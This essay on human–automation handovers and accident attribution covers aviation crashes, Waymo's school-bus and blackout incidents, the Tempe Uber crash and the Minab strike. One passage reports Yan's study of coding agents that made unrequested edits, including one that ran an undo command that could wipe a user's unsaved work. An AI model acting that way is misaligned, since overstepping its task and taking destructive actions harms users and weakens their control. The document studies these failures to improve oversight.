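Researchers in this field mostly want machines to be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that people can see what a machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change what it does. Jalaeian and colleagues turned this and related advice into 14 rules of thumb for designers, which they call joint activity heuristics. One is that a display should show the current mode, the machine's goal in that mode, and what will make it switch to another. Others are that users should be able to predict the machine's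 behaviour and take full control.

Jalaeian and colleagues drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, 21 people in all. Practitioners have used the rules to rate designs, but nobody has yet shown that better-rated designs produce fewer surprises. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests in practice.

Showing the mode is the easiest of these to do and may achieve the least. Aircraft displays already showed the mode when pilots missed a third of the changes, and at Bangalore the supervising pilot read it aloud. A better display would show what the mode implies, such as by drawing the path the aircraft will follow if nobody intervenes. In the MD-88 simulator, a line passing straight through 5,000 feet would have been much harder to miss than a blank window. Sarter and Woods also suggest using sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already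 busy. US rules introduced in 2006 require designers to consider past sources of mode confusion, such as similar knobs for speed and heading, and the accompanying guidance recommends an alert before the autopilot reaches its limits. But every new sound competes with the others, and a chime for each mode change would add to the load on the plant operator with forty alarms.

It is even harder to reveal that a machine's model of the world is wrong, since the machine can't detect the error itself. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo propose showing its output next to the data it used and other data about the situation. This may not be enough, because misleading predictions swayed the nurses in Morey and Rayo's earlier experiment even when they could see the patient's data.

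Removing modes is a more promising way to make a machine predictable. A typical airliner had about 25 modes in 2004. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a new flight guidance system with only seven, covering everything from taxiing to landing. Their names, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", would describe what the aircraft is doing. The article gives no results from pilots using the system. Airlines also want many of the existing modes because they save fuel or suit particular airports, so removing them may make flights less efficient. Where the modes have to stay, training can concentrate on the transitions between them. Sarter and Woods recommend practising these in realistic situations, since pilots who can recite the rules may still fail to apply them.

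The 737 MAX is a strong argument for letting people override the machine, but that principle assumes that the person is right. At Bangalore the flying pilot eventually pulled his control stick all the way back, which in many aircraft could have caused a stall at that speed. The A320's computers limited how far the nose could rise relative to the airflow, and they commanded full power at about the same moment as he did. This came too late to save the aircraft, but full control over the nose would not have helped the pilots. A workable compromise may be to let people override a protection through a deliberate, practised action, and to make sure they can still fly the aircraft afterwards.

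After the crash at Bangalore, Airbus changed the A320 so that the engines automatically return to maintaining speed if it drops too low on final approach. That would probably have saved the flight, but it also added another mode change that pilots don't command, so they need to know about it in advance.

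## What goes wrong when a decision passes between machine and person?

At Bangalore, the automatic thrust stopped holding the aircraft's speed, and neither pilot took over the task. In a handover, control or a decision passes between machine and person. An autopilot hands over control when it disconnects, while a driverless car that sends a question to a remote worker hands over one decision but keeps control.

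Both kinds go through roughly the same steps, and each step can fail. Suppose the aid in the invented plant can't determine whether the falling pressure reading comes from a leak or a bad gauge. It prompts the operator with the question, "Is the pressure gauge faulty?"

| Step | How it could fail in the plant |
| --- | --- |
| The machine detects that it needs help | The aid is confident that the gauge is faulty, so it never asks |
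| The machine asks | The question appears among forty alarms |
| The machine supplies context | The screen shows the pressure but not the pump's rising speed, which would point to a leak |
| The person builds a picture | The operator has been restarting motors and hasn't looked at the cooling circuit for ten minutes |
| The person answers or takes control | The operator doesn't know, but the only buttons are "yes" and "no" |
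| The machine uses the answer | The aid treats a guess as a fact and drops the alarm |

If a handover has six steps, each step works 98% of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier one, about one handover in nine will go wrong. An engineer who tested any single step would probably be satisfied with it.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

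The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. Then a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

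Stopping was correct, and if the car had stayed where it was until the stop arms folded in, it would have complied with the law without anyone's help. The worker's answer was wrong, but the NTSB does not explain in its account why the worker gave it or how the car's software used it.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), its workers get live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind the video. The NTSB doesn't say which of these the Michigan worker had on screen, or for how long. This could matter a great deal, because a worker who relied on the 3D picture would have repeated any mistake the car's software had made about the bus. The video could also have been misleading, since a passing vehicle might have blocked the view, and four drivers going past the bus may have suggested that it wasn't loading.

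Waymo's workers also start each request without knowing what is happening on the street. Bainbridge's manual operators came to work early to avoid starting that way. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that its workers don't monitor particular cars. They answer a request, typically within seconds, and return to a pool to wait for one from another car.

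The question combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Someone who saw the bus clearly but couldn't make out the lights might also have answered "No" if "I can't tell" wasn't an option. The NTSB quotes the question but doesn't list the possible answers. "Are the stop arms out?" would have been easier to answer and harder to misread.

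### Checking the answer

Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars can reject a worker's suggestions, and that it designs them to refuse unsafe paths. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, for example by looking for a cyclist in the way. An answer about a traffic signal is harder to check, since unclear sensor data may be the reason the car asked. The NTSB's account doesn't mention any check on the "No".

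Even when a car's sensor evidence is uncertain, the car should still use it alongside the worker's answer. Suppose the sensors put the chance that the signals are active at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. A "No" is then 49 times more likely if the signals are off than if they are on, so it cuts the odds to 9 to 49. That leaves about a 16% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for driving past children. A second worker's "No" would cut the chance to about 0.4%, but only if the two workers make mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if both were looking at the same blocked camera.

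A worker's wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may hit a child rather than just wait unnecessarily and annoy the drivers behind it. It would be reasonable to keep the car stopped after a single "Yes" and to require more evidence before a "No" lets it move.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does, at least for answers about traffic signals. The report also raises the possibility that the worker had no US driver's licence or that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither seems a promising explanation. The licence problem concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this worker was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about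 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still, though the connection could have been unusually slow that morning.

### The same violation for a different reason

Waymo cars had passed school buses in Austin before. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the earlier cases to its driving software and did not mention remote workers. An update that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Police issued 12 citations for this between late September and mid-November.

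Waymo finished correcting the software in all 3,067 affected cars on November 17, eight weeks before the January incident on East Oltorf Street. That incident looks like a failed handover, whereas the earlier ones look like faults in the machine alone, though a camera on the bus would record much the same violation in each. Correcting how the car predicts a bus's behaviour does not prevent a person in Michigan from giving the car a wrong answer.

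The fix may also have been incomplete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later violations.

The NTSB is also still investigating. It has added an incident from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Its March 3 account of the January incident is preliminary and does not determine the probable cause, and no final report appears to have come out since. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while NHTSA's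 investigations can lead to recalls.

Some people have not waited for a finding. In March the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined that. According to the article, Waymo and the school district were planning tests with real buses to study the lighting patterns of the stop arms, which suggests Waymo thought the car's view of the signals was worth examining too.

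### Seventy people and three thousand cars

A handover also fails when nobody is free to respond. On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to almost a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and a surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for confirmation in streets that were already jammed. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

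Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. That can be plenty on an ordinary day but not in a blackout. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds to answer, so 70 workers can handle 210 a minute. If each car asks once every 20 minutes, 150 questions arrive per minute and nobody waits long. Now suppose a blackout makes 1,000 of the cars ask every five minutes. Questions arrive at 300 a minute, and after ten minutes 900 are waiting. A car that asks then will wait more than four minutes. These rates are invented, and the example ignores that workers can answer only the kinds of question they have trained for, which would make the queue longer.

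Average response times can hide this problem. Waymo told the senator that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. Even if that is true over a year, the wait could be much longer on the one afternoon when a third of a city loses power. The cars need help at the same time because the same event confuses all of them.

Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society speculated that the workers did reply but the cars found none of their suggestions acceptable. Waymo's account doesn't support this. It would be the opposite of what happened in Austin, where a car accepted advice too readily and passed a school bus, and would show that a car can also strand itself by rejecting advice too readily.

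Waymo's remedy is to alert its cars to power failures so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". That will shorten the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution. To judge what it would lose by removing the check, the company would need to know how often the confirmations had caught a mistake.

### Air France 447

A robotaxi can usually stop while it waits for an answer, but an airliner can't stop in flight, so its pilots have to take control immediately when the automation disengages.

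On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crossing the Atlantic at night at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became unreliable, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the copilot at the controls announced almost immediately that he had control, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

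The machine handled the first step of this handover well, detecting that its data was no longer reliable, but it supplied context poorly. The pilots got a burst of warnings and messages, none of which made it clear that the speed probes had failed and that the aircraft was otherwise flying normally. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged, the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude until the readings recovered, which took less than a minute.

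The handover also changed what the controls did. Like the A320 at Bangalore, an A330 normally prevents pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. That protection switched off when the aircraft lost valid speed readings, so the copilot could now make a mistake that the aircraft would have blocked a few seconds earlier.

A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depends on, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back, so anyone judging by the aircraft's responses would have concluded that lowering the nose was the problem.

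The captain had been resting and came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He then had to work out what the aircraft was doing and what his colleagues had already tried.

Other crews lost their airspeed readings on similar aircraft and kept control, so the sudden handover can't be the whole explanation. The BEA also found that neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds, which is the kind of gap Bainbridge had warned about.

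### Fast takeovers and good ones

The copilot took control within a couple of seconds, which would be an excellent result in an experiment that measured only takeover time. Most takeover experiments use driving simulators, and the better ones also measure how well people drive afterwards.

Takeover times vary widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back the wheel when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 200 feet in the shorter time and half a mile in the longer. The slowest drivers might have hurried in an emergency, but a designer who bases the warning time on the average driver will leave many others too little time.

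Giving a person less time to take over can make their response faster but worse. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked the traffic around them less.

Drivers also need time to settle after taking the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, switched off a simulated car's automation either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the switch came at a predictable time, but in both conditions they needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A log would show the driver in control from the first second, even though they were driving worse than usual for most of the next half mile.

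*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a message on a screen. They were also quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Volunteers in a simulator may face several takeovers in an hour, while a driver on the road may go months without one, so takeovers on the road probably take longer than they do in the experiments.

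Unlike these drivers, a police officer at the scene of a shooting had to work out how to switch the automation off when an empty Waymo car was in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he got into the car after about 30 seconds, then needed almost another minute, while talking to Waymo, to disengage the automation and drive into a parking garage. Although that is quick for someone who has never driven the car, it is slow for clearing a road in an emergency.

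### Talking to a teammate that is failing

When a machine fails, people often have to recover together, and what they tell each other affects the recovery. Researchers in Arizona studied this with 22 teams that flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. In each team, one participant planned the route and another photographed targets. The third member, the pilot, was supposedly an AI but was really an experimenter in another room, who followed a script so that the researchers could schedule the pilot's failures. All three communicated by text.

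Each team flew ten 40-minute missions. From the second mission on, every mission included one display failure, such as the pilot's display no longer showing the aircraft's altitude, and one failure by the pilot, who might ask the same question repeatedly, leave a target before the photographer had a picture, or keep adjusting the altitude for the wrong target. The team could recover only if someone noticed the failure and sent the right information.

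The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by their scores and the number of failures they overcame. They then counted messages that volunteered information and messages that asked for it. The table gives the rates per minute for the eight best and seven weakest teams.

| | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best teams, volunteering | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
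| Weakest teams, volunteering | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Best teams, asking | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Weakest teams, asking | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

The best teams volunteered more information in every condition, with the largest increase when the pilot failed. The weakest teams responded to a confused pilot in about the same way as to a blank screen. The groups didn't differ in how many messages they sent overall, so message volume doesn't explain the result. The best teams also asked for more information when things got difficult, although the researchers had expected them to ask less because asking and answering takes two messages. Teams volunteered more and asked less only in missions that combined the worst failures of both kinds.

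Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers set up the experiment. Teams could overcome the failures only by communicating, and the researchers judged teams by how many failures they overcame. The message counts also appear to include the pilot's own messages, so a pilot that kept repeating a question would have raised the rate of asking on its own. The researchers also didn't tell some teams to volunteer information and others not to, so skilled teams may simply do more of it. It would take another experiment to show that training people to volunteer information helps them recover from failures.

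The idea is still useful for handovers because volunteering information is one way to repair common ground, and a yes-or-no question doesn't allow it. If the worker in Michigan had been able to reply "There's a bus, but I can't see its lights", that information could have kept the car where it was.

### Stopping a machine halfway through a job

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on someone's behalf, and they can take many steps before anyone looks. A person who takes over from one has to find out what it has already done, whereas a person who takes over a car can usually see where it is. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public complaints about three coding agents.

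In 16 of the 30 incidents, people noticed the problem only after it had done damage, and in none did they notice before the action began. Yan chose incidents in which something had already gone wrong, so the sample would rarely include people who caught an agent in time. It therefore can't show how often agents escape control, and one researcher did all the coding. The sample is more informative about what happens when people intervene. They fully contained the problem in six cases, partly contained it in eight, and failed to contain it in another eight.

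One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether that would also destroy the user's unsaved work. In another incident, one part of the software reported an error after a different part had already completed the change. The error prompted a retry, which duplicated the work.

Recovery often meant working out which record of the work was accurate. After an unexpected shutdown, one user resumed a session and finished the job. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it because the agent might have repeated steps that had already taken effect.

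Yan recommends that software show what it will replay before it offers to continue, and that it separate completed actions from cancelled ones. The same would help in the plant. If the operator halts an automatic restart halfway through, some valves will have moved and others won't have. If the screen reads only "Restart stopped", the operator has to find out which ones moved.

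## Why is it hard to say where the breakdown occurred?

Investigators have to work out which step failed from the evidence that remains, and that evidence often fits several answers. An operator who takes over a half-finished restart can still check the valves, but by the time investigators arrive, the valves have moved again, the screens have changed and everyone knows the outcome.

### One log, five explanations

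Suppose the reactor in the invented plant loses its cooling, and investigators have a complete computer log. The log shows that the pressure alarm went off, the aid ranked it 34th, and the operator never opened the list, but at least five explanations of the breakdown fit that record.

| Explanation | What was going on | What might prevent a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | The operator's mind had wandered | Shorter shifts |
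| Misplaced trust | The operator thought the aid never buried anything serious | Practice on cases where the aid is wrong |
| A poor display | The operator didn't notice that there were more alarms | A prominent count of the hidden ones |
| A wrong mental model | The operator took rank to mean importance | Teaching what the score measures |
| Overload | The operator meant to open the list but never had a free minute | Fewer alarms or more staff |

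Different causes need mostly different remedies. If the operator was overloaded, practice on the aid's mistakes will make them want to check the list but won't give them time to do it.

If the investigators start by giving each of the five explanations a 20% chance, evidence should change those probabilities only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. An unopened list is equally likely under all five, so the investigators should still give each a 20% chance after reading the log. Recording the pump's speed every millisecond would not help them distinguish the explanations. Anyone who feels more certain after reading the log is probably relying on a general opinion of operators or machines.

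More than one explanation can be true at once. A busy operator has a reason to trust the aid, and an operator who trusts it has no reason to look for hidden alarms. In the complacency experiments, people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks, so "too busy" and "too trusting" could describe the same behaviour.

### When every cause is necessary

Even knowing all the facts would not settle where the breakdown occurred. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook summarise research on disasters in complex systems, which found that accidents come from several small failures, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". Many of these failures are present for years before they happen to coincide.

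Suppose an accident at the plant requires three things in the same burst of alarms. The aid must misrank a serious alarm (probability 0.01). The pump's speed, which would reveal the leak, must be missing from the screen (0.5). And the operator must be too busy to look for the speed (0.2). If these are independent, the probability of an accident is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 100 accidents in 100,000 bursts.

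Halving the probability of any one of the three factors would prevent 50 of the 100 accidents, and removing that factor would prevent all of them. In that sense, each factor is responsible for 100% of the accidents, and the three shares add up to 300%. Giving each factor a third of the blame makes the total 100%, but it doesn't show which factor to fix. That depends on how far the owners can reduce each probability and how much it would cost. Here are some invented prices.

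| Fix | Change in probability | Accidents left out of 100 | Cost | Cost per accident prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the aid | 0.01 to 0.005 | 50 | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Keep pump speed on the screen | 0.5 to 0.05 | 10 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| Add a second operator at busy times | 0.2 to 0.1 | 50 | $2 million | $40,000 |

Improving the aid is the least cost-effective fix in the table, even though a jury might well blame the aid most because it made the only outright error. The fix becomes even less cost-effective once the owners have changed the screen, because it would then prevent five accidents instead of 50. The value of a fix depends on what else has already changed, which is another reason no fixed share of the blame can guide repairs.

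The earlier figure assumes that the three factors are independent, which is optimistic. A flood of alarms keeps the operator busy and pushes the pump's speed off the screen, and the aid may also handle it badly. Suppose the cue is always hidden when the operator is busy, and the aid errs in 4% of busy bursts and 0.25% of the others. The three averages can stay the same, but the probability of an accident rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.008, eight times the earlier figure. Someone who checked each factor separately would miss this increase, and also miss that the best remedy may be to cut the number of alarms.

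Causes can also combine so that none of them looks necessary. Suppose the aid ranked the alarm so low that the operator missed it, and the labels on two valves were swapped, so the operator would have opened the wrong valve even after reading the alarm. Correcting only the ranking or only the labels would not have prevented the accident. An investigator who asks of each fault whether the accident would have happened without it will answer yes both times and wrongly rule out both faults.

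### Knowing how it ended

With so many contributors, people need some rule for when to stop looking. Woods and Cook observe that the search tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. In 1947, investigators blamed a series of American military crashes on pilot error, because the aircraft were flyable and the instruments had shown what the pilots needed to know. The psychologists Fitts and Jones then found that pilots often misread those instruments or moved the wrong control because of the cockpit's design. These mistakes usually had no consequences, because the pilot caught them or nothing else was wrong at the time.

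Investigators also know which of the forty alarms mattered, which the operator didn't know at the time. Experiments have shown how much this kind of knowledge distorts judgement. Typically, two groups read accounts of a decision that differ only in whether it ended badly or harmlessly. The group that reads the bad ending judges the decision more harshly, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthesiologists consistently rated the same care as substandard when the patient came to harm and acceptable when the patient did not.

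Hindsight bias is the related tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff first demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to estimate how likely historical events had been. Those who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than those who didn't, even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know. People in such experiments overestimate what they would have foreseen and what others did foresee. They also misremember their own earlier expectations, and warning them about the bias does not remove it.

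A timeline of an accident has a similar effect. The pilots at Bangalore had dozens of numbers in front of them, but the usual table of the last 38 seconds shows little besides their falling speed, so it is hard to read without getting angry at them.

Correcting for hindsight does not always excuse the operator, though. Suppose that in a typical burst of alarms at the plant, 30 stay off the main screen, and that in one burst out of 20 these include a serious alarm. Reading all 30 at 10 seconds each takes five minutes. That seems reasonable for a 5% chance of finding a fault that could destroy the reactor, even without knowing that an accident would follow. But the operator would have needed to know the 5% figure, and perhaps nobody had worked it out.

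Hindsight also biases people who blame the designers. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable about an operator who types the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some visitors blame the managers and designers for setting him up to fail. The designers protest that they couldn't have known what would happen, and the visitors, reminded that they have the benefit of hindsight, have no answer. The plant's designers could make the same protest. They had a sensible reason for scoring alarms the way they did, and their choice looks like a blunder mainly because of this leak.

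Woods and colleagues conclude that attributing error is "fundamentally a social and psychological process" and not a technical one. This goes a little far, because some of the evidence is factual. The list stayed closed, and the 5% figure would also be a fact if someone had counted. But whether the operator should have opened the list depends partly on the standard applied, and people choose standards for a purpose, such as deciding whom to retrain, what to redesign or whom to sue.

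### Two verdicts on the crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The employee's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact.

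According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to prevent hard stops for false alarms. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled that whenever Uber's software was driving.

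In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB also put the operator first, giving the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. But it added that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators weakly and done too little about their complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and it rarely checked its video of operators at work.

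Both verdicts can be right. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant broke the law, though it can consider Uber's removal of the second crew member when sentencing. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future crashes. Volvo ran 20 simulated versions of this crash with its own braking system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time too. As in the example with three factors, the crash seems to have required both a distracted operator and a disabled braking system, and punishing the operator doesn't fix the braking system.

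The prosecution can still serve a purpose, because the threat of punishment may deter operators from putting on a television show, even though nobody chooses to have their attention fade after half an hour of watching a machine do well. But the operator disputed that she had been watching the show. She said she was only listening to it and was looking down at work messages. The NTSB didn't accept this, but a video of her face would look much the same whether she was privately distracted by the show or reading messages, a task her employer had given her to do while monitoring the car.

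### What the records leave out

The Tempe crash left unusually good records. The BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia left only two seconds of sensor data, and the NTSB has not published what Waymo's worker could see in the Austin incident. Even a complete log of inputs and outputs leaves out how the person interpreted them. Engineers mostly decide what to store based on what they will need to debug the machine, so evidence of a machine fault probably survives more often than evidence of a misunderstanding. The company that holds the log may also have a conflict of interest because it is being sued over the incident.

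A learned model makes the breakdown harder to locate because it has no written rules for investigators to check. If the plant's aid is a learned model, its ranking comes from millions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no single number represents a rule such as "slow leaks can wait".

Investigators can still give the aid the same forty alarms and see whether it ranks the leak 34th again. They need the exact inputs and model version to do this, and a supplier that updates its product every month may have kept neither. A successful replay would confirm what the aid did but not why, so they still wouldn't know whether it also ranks slow leaks in other circuits too low. If the aid is a language model, they can ask it for its reasons, but it will generate the answer after the event, and that answer may not match the computation that produced the ranking.

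It may not be clear whether the aid made an error. A gauge that reads 8 bar when the pressure is 7.5 is clearly faulty. But if nobody wrote down how the aid should rank a slow leak during a power dip, ranking it 34th doesn't violate any specification. One investigator will call the ranking a machine fault and another will call it a coordination breakdown, even though they may agree on every fact.

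### Do "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

When the records run out, investigators often fill the gap with a state of mind. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, attacked this habit. A folk model, in their sense, is an everyday notion that has acquired scientific standing without earning it. They took complacency as their main example and made three charges:

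- It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into specifics that someone could measure. Why did the pilot miss the mode change? Because he was complacent. How do we know he was complacent? He missed the mode change.
- Nothing could prove it false. If the pilot never looked at the display, he was complacent, and if he looked and didn't react, he was complacent in a different way.
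- It spreads to situations it was never meant for, as when a finding about people juggling a joystick and some gauges turns into an explanation of a shipwreck.

They proposed that the field should pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against critics. They complained that the critics had caricatured their framework for designing automation as "abracadabra". Their main point was that all three concepts are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings.

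The distinction matters because it avoids circular reasoning. An experimenter can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator what the cooling pressure is. The answer doesn't depend on whether the operator later saves the reactor. A well-informed operator can still lose the reactor, as the second 737 MAX crew lost their aircraft, and a badly informed one can save it by luck. This makes situation awareness testable as an explanation, because it would count against it if people who answered badly did no worse afterwards. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment supported the explanation, since poor awareness was associated with slow decisions.

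This is a good reply, but complacency, the critics' own example, is not one of the three concepts it defends. Parasuraman addressed complacency with Manzey in a 2010 review, which tied it to how people divide their attention. Attention is easier to measure, since a camera can record where people look. But the measurements still have to be compared with a standard, as the engineers Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000. Suppose an operator has 20 gauges to watch and can read one every three seconds, so each gets read once a minute. If a fault shows for only 30 seconds, even the most diligent operator will miss it half the time. A missed fault therefore can't prove complacency unless someone also shows that the operator looked less often than the task required.

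Both sides have since added to the argument without settling it. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists two of her meta-analyses on measuring situation awareness, including one from 2020 on the divergence between people's ratings of their own awareness and objective tests of it. That divergence supports the idea that there is something to measure, but it is a problem for investigators, who usually have only the operator's word. The critics have added the ethical objection that coroners and courts now treat "losing situation awareness" as something a person can be guilty of. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker make a related complaint about "non-compliance", a common explanation after accidents. The way people actually work always differs from the written procedures, so an investigator who looks for a departure from procedure will find one, and would also have found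 one on days without an accident.

Each side seems right about a different use of the terms "awareness" and "trust". The terms are legitimate and often useful in experiments that measure them separately from the outcome. They add nothing when an accident report infers them from the outcome, as at Bangalore, where nobody measured the pilots' awareness of their airspeed during the flight.

One way to test a term like "complacency" or "over-reliance" in a report is to delete it and see what is lost. Replacing the NTSB's remark that Uber did too little about its operators' complacency with the facts that Uber had removed the second crew member and seldom checked the video loses very little. "Over-reliance" in the San Antonio crash adds somewhat more, because it implies that the driver would have watched the road more if he had been steering himself, a claim the gaze record doesn't contain. That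 claim could be false, for example if he looked at his screen just as much when driving by hand.

However, explanations of a breakdown should not leave out states of mind altogether. If the airline captain who climbed through 5,000 feet had not said that the limit "didn't arm", his mistake would look like carelessness. His words are evidence, independent of the outcome, of what he believed, and any explanation that appeals to a state of mind should have similar evidence.

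### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175, most of them children. That day the US military struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture, and suggests which unit could strike a target and how.

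Nine months later, there is still no official public account of how a school got onto the target list. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general in charge of the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version in April, and that US Central Command, which ran the strikes, has held it since. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of November 26. Most of what the public knows about the internal process comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a different account from CNN.

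| Claim | Who makes it | Can outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the military base next door | Commercial satellite images show it | Yes |
| The US carried out the strike | A UN fact-finding mission; US officials describing a preliminary military finding | Partly |
| US databases still listed the site as military | Unnamed officials | No |
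| Users expected Maven to flag stale records | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg | No |
| Users ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Three unnamed sources, to CNN | No |
| There is no evidence that the software was at fault | Palantir | No |

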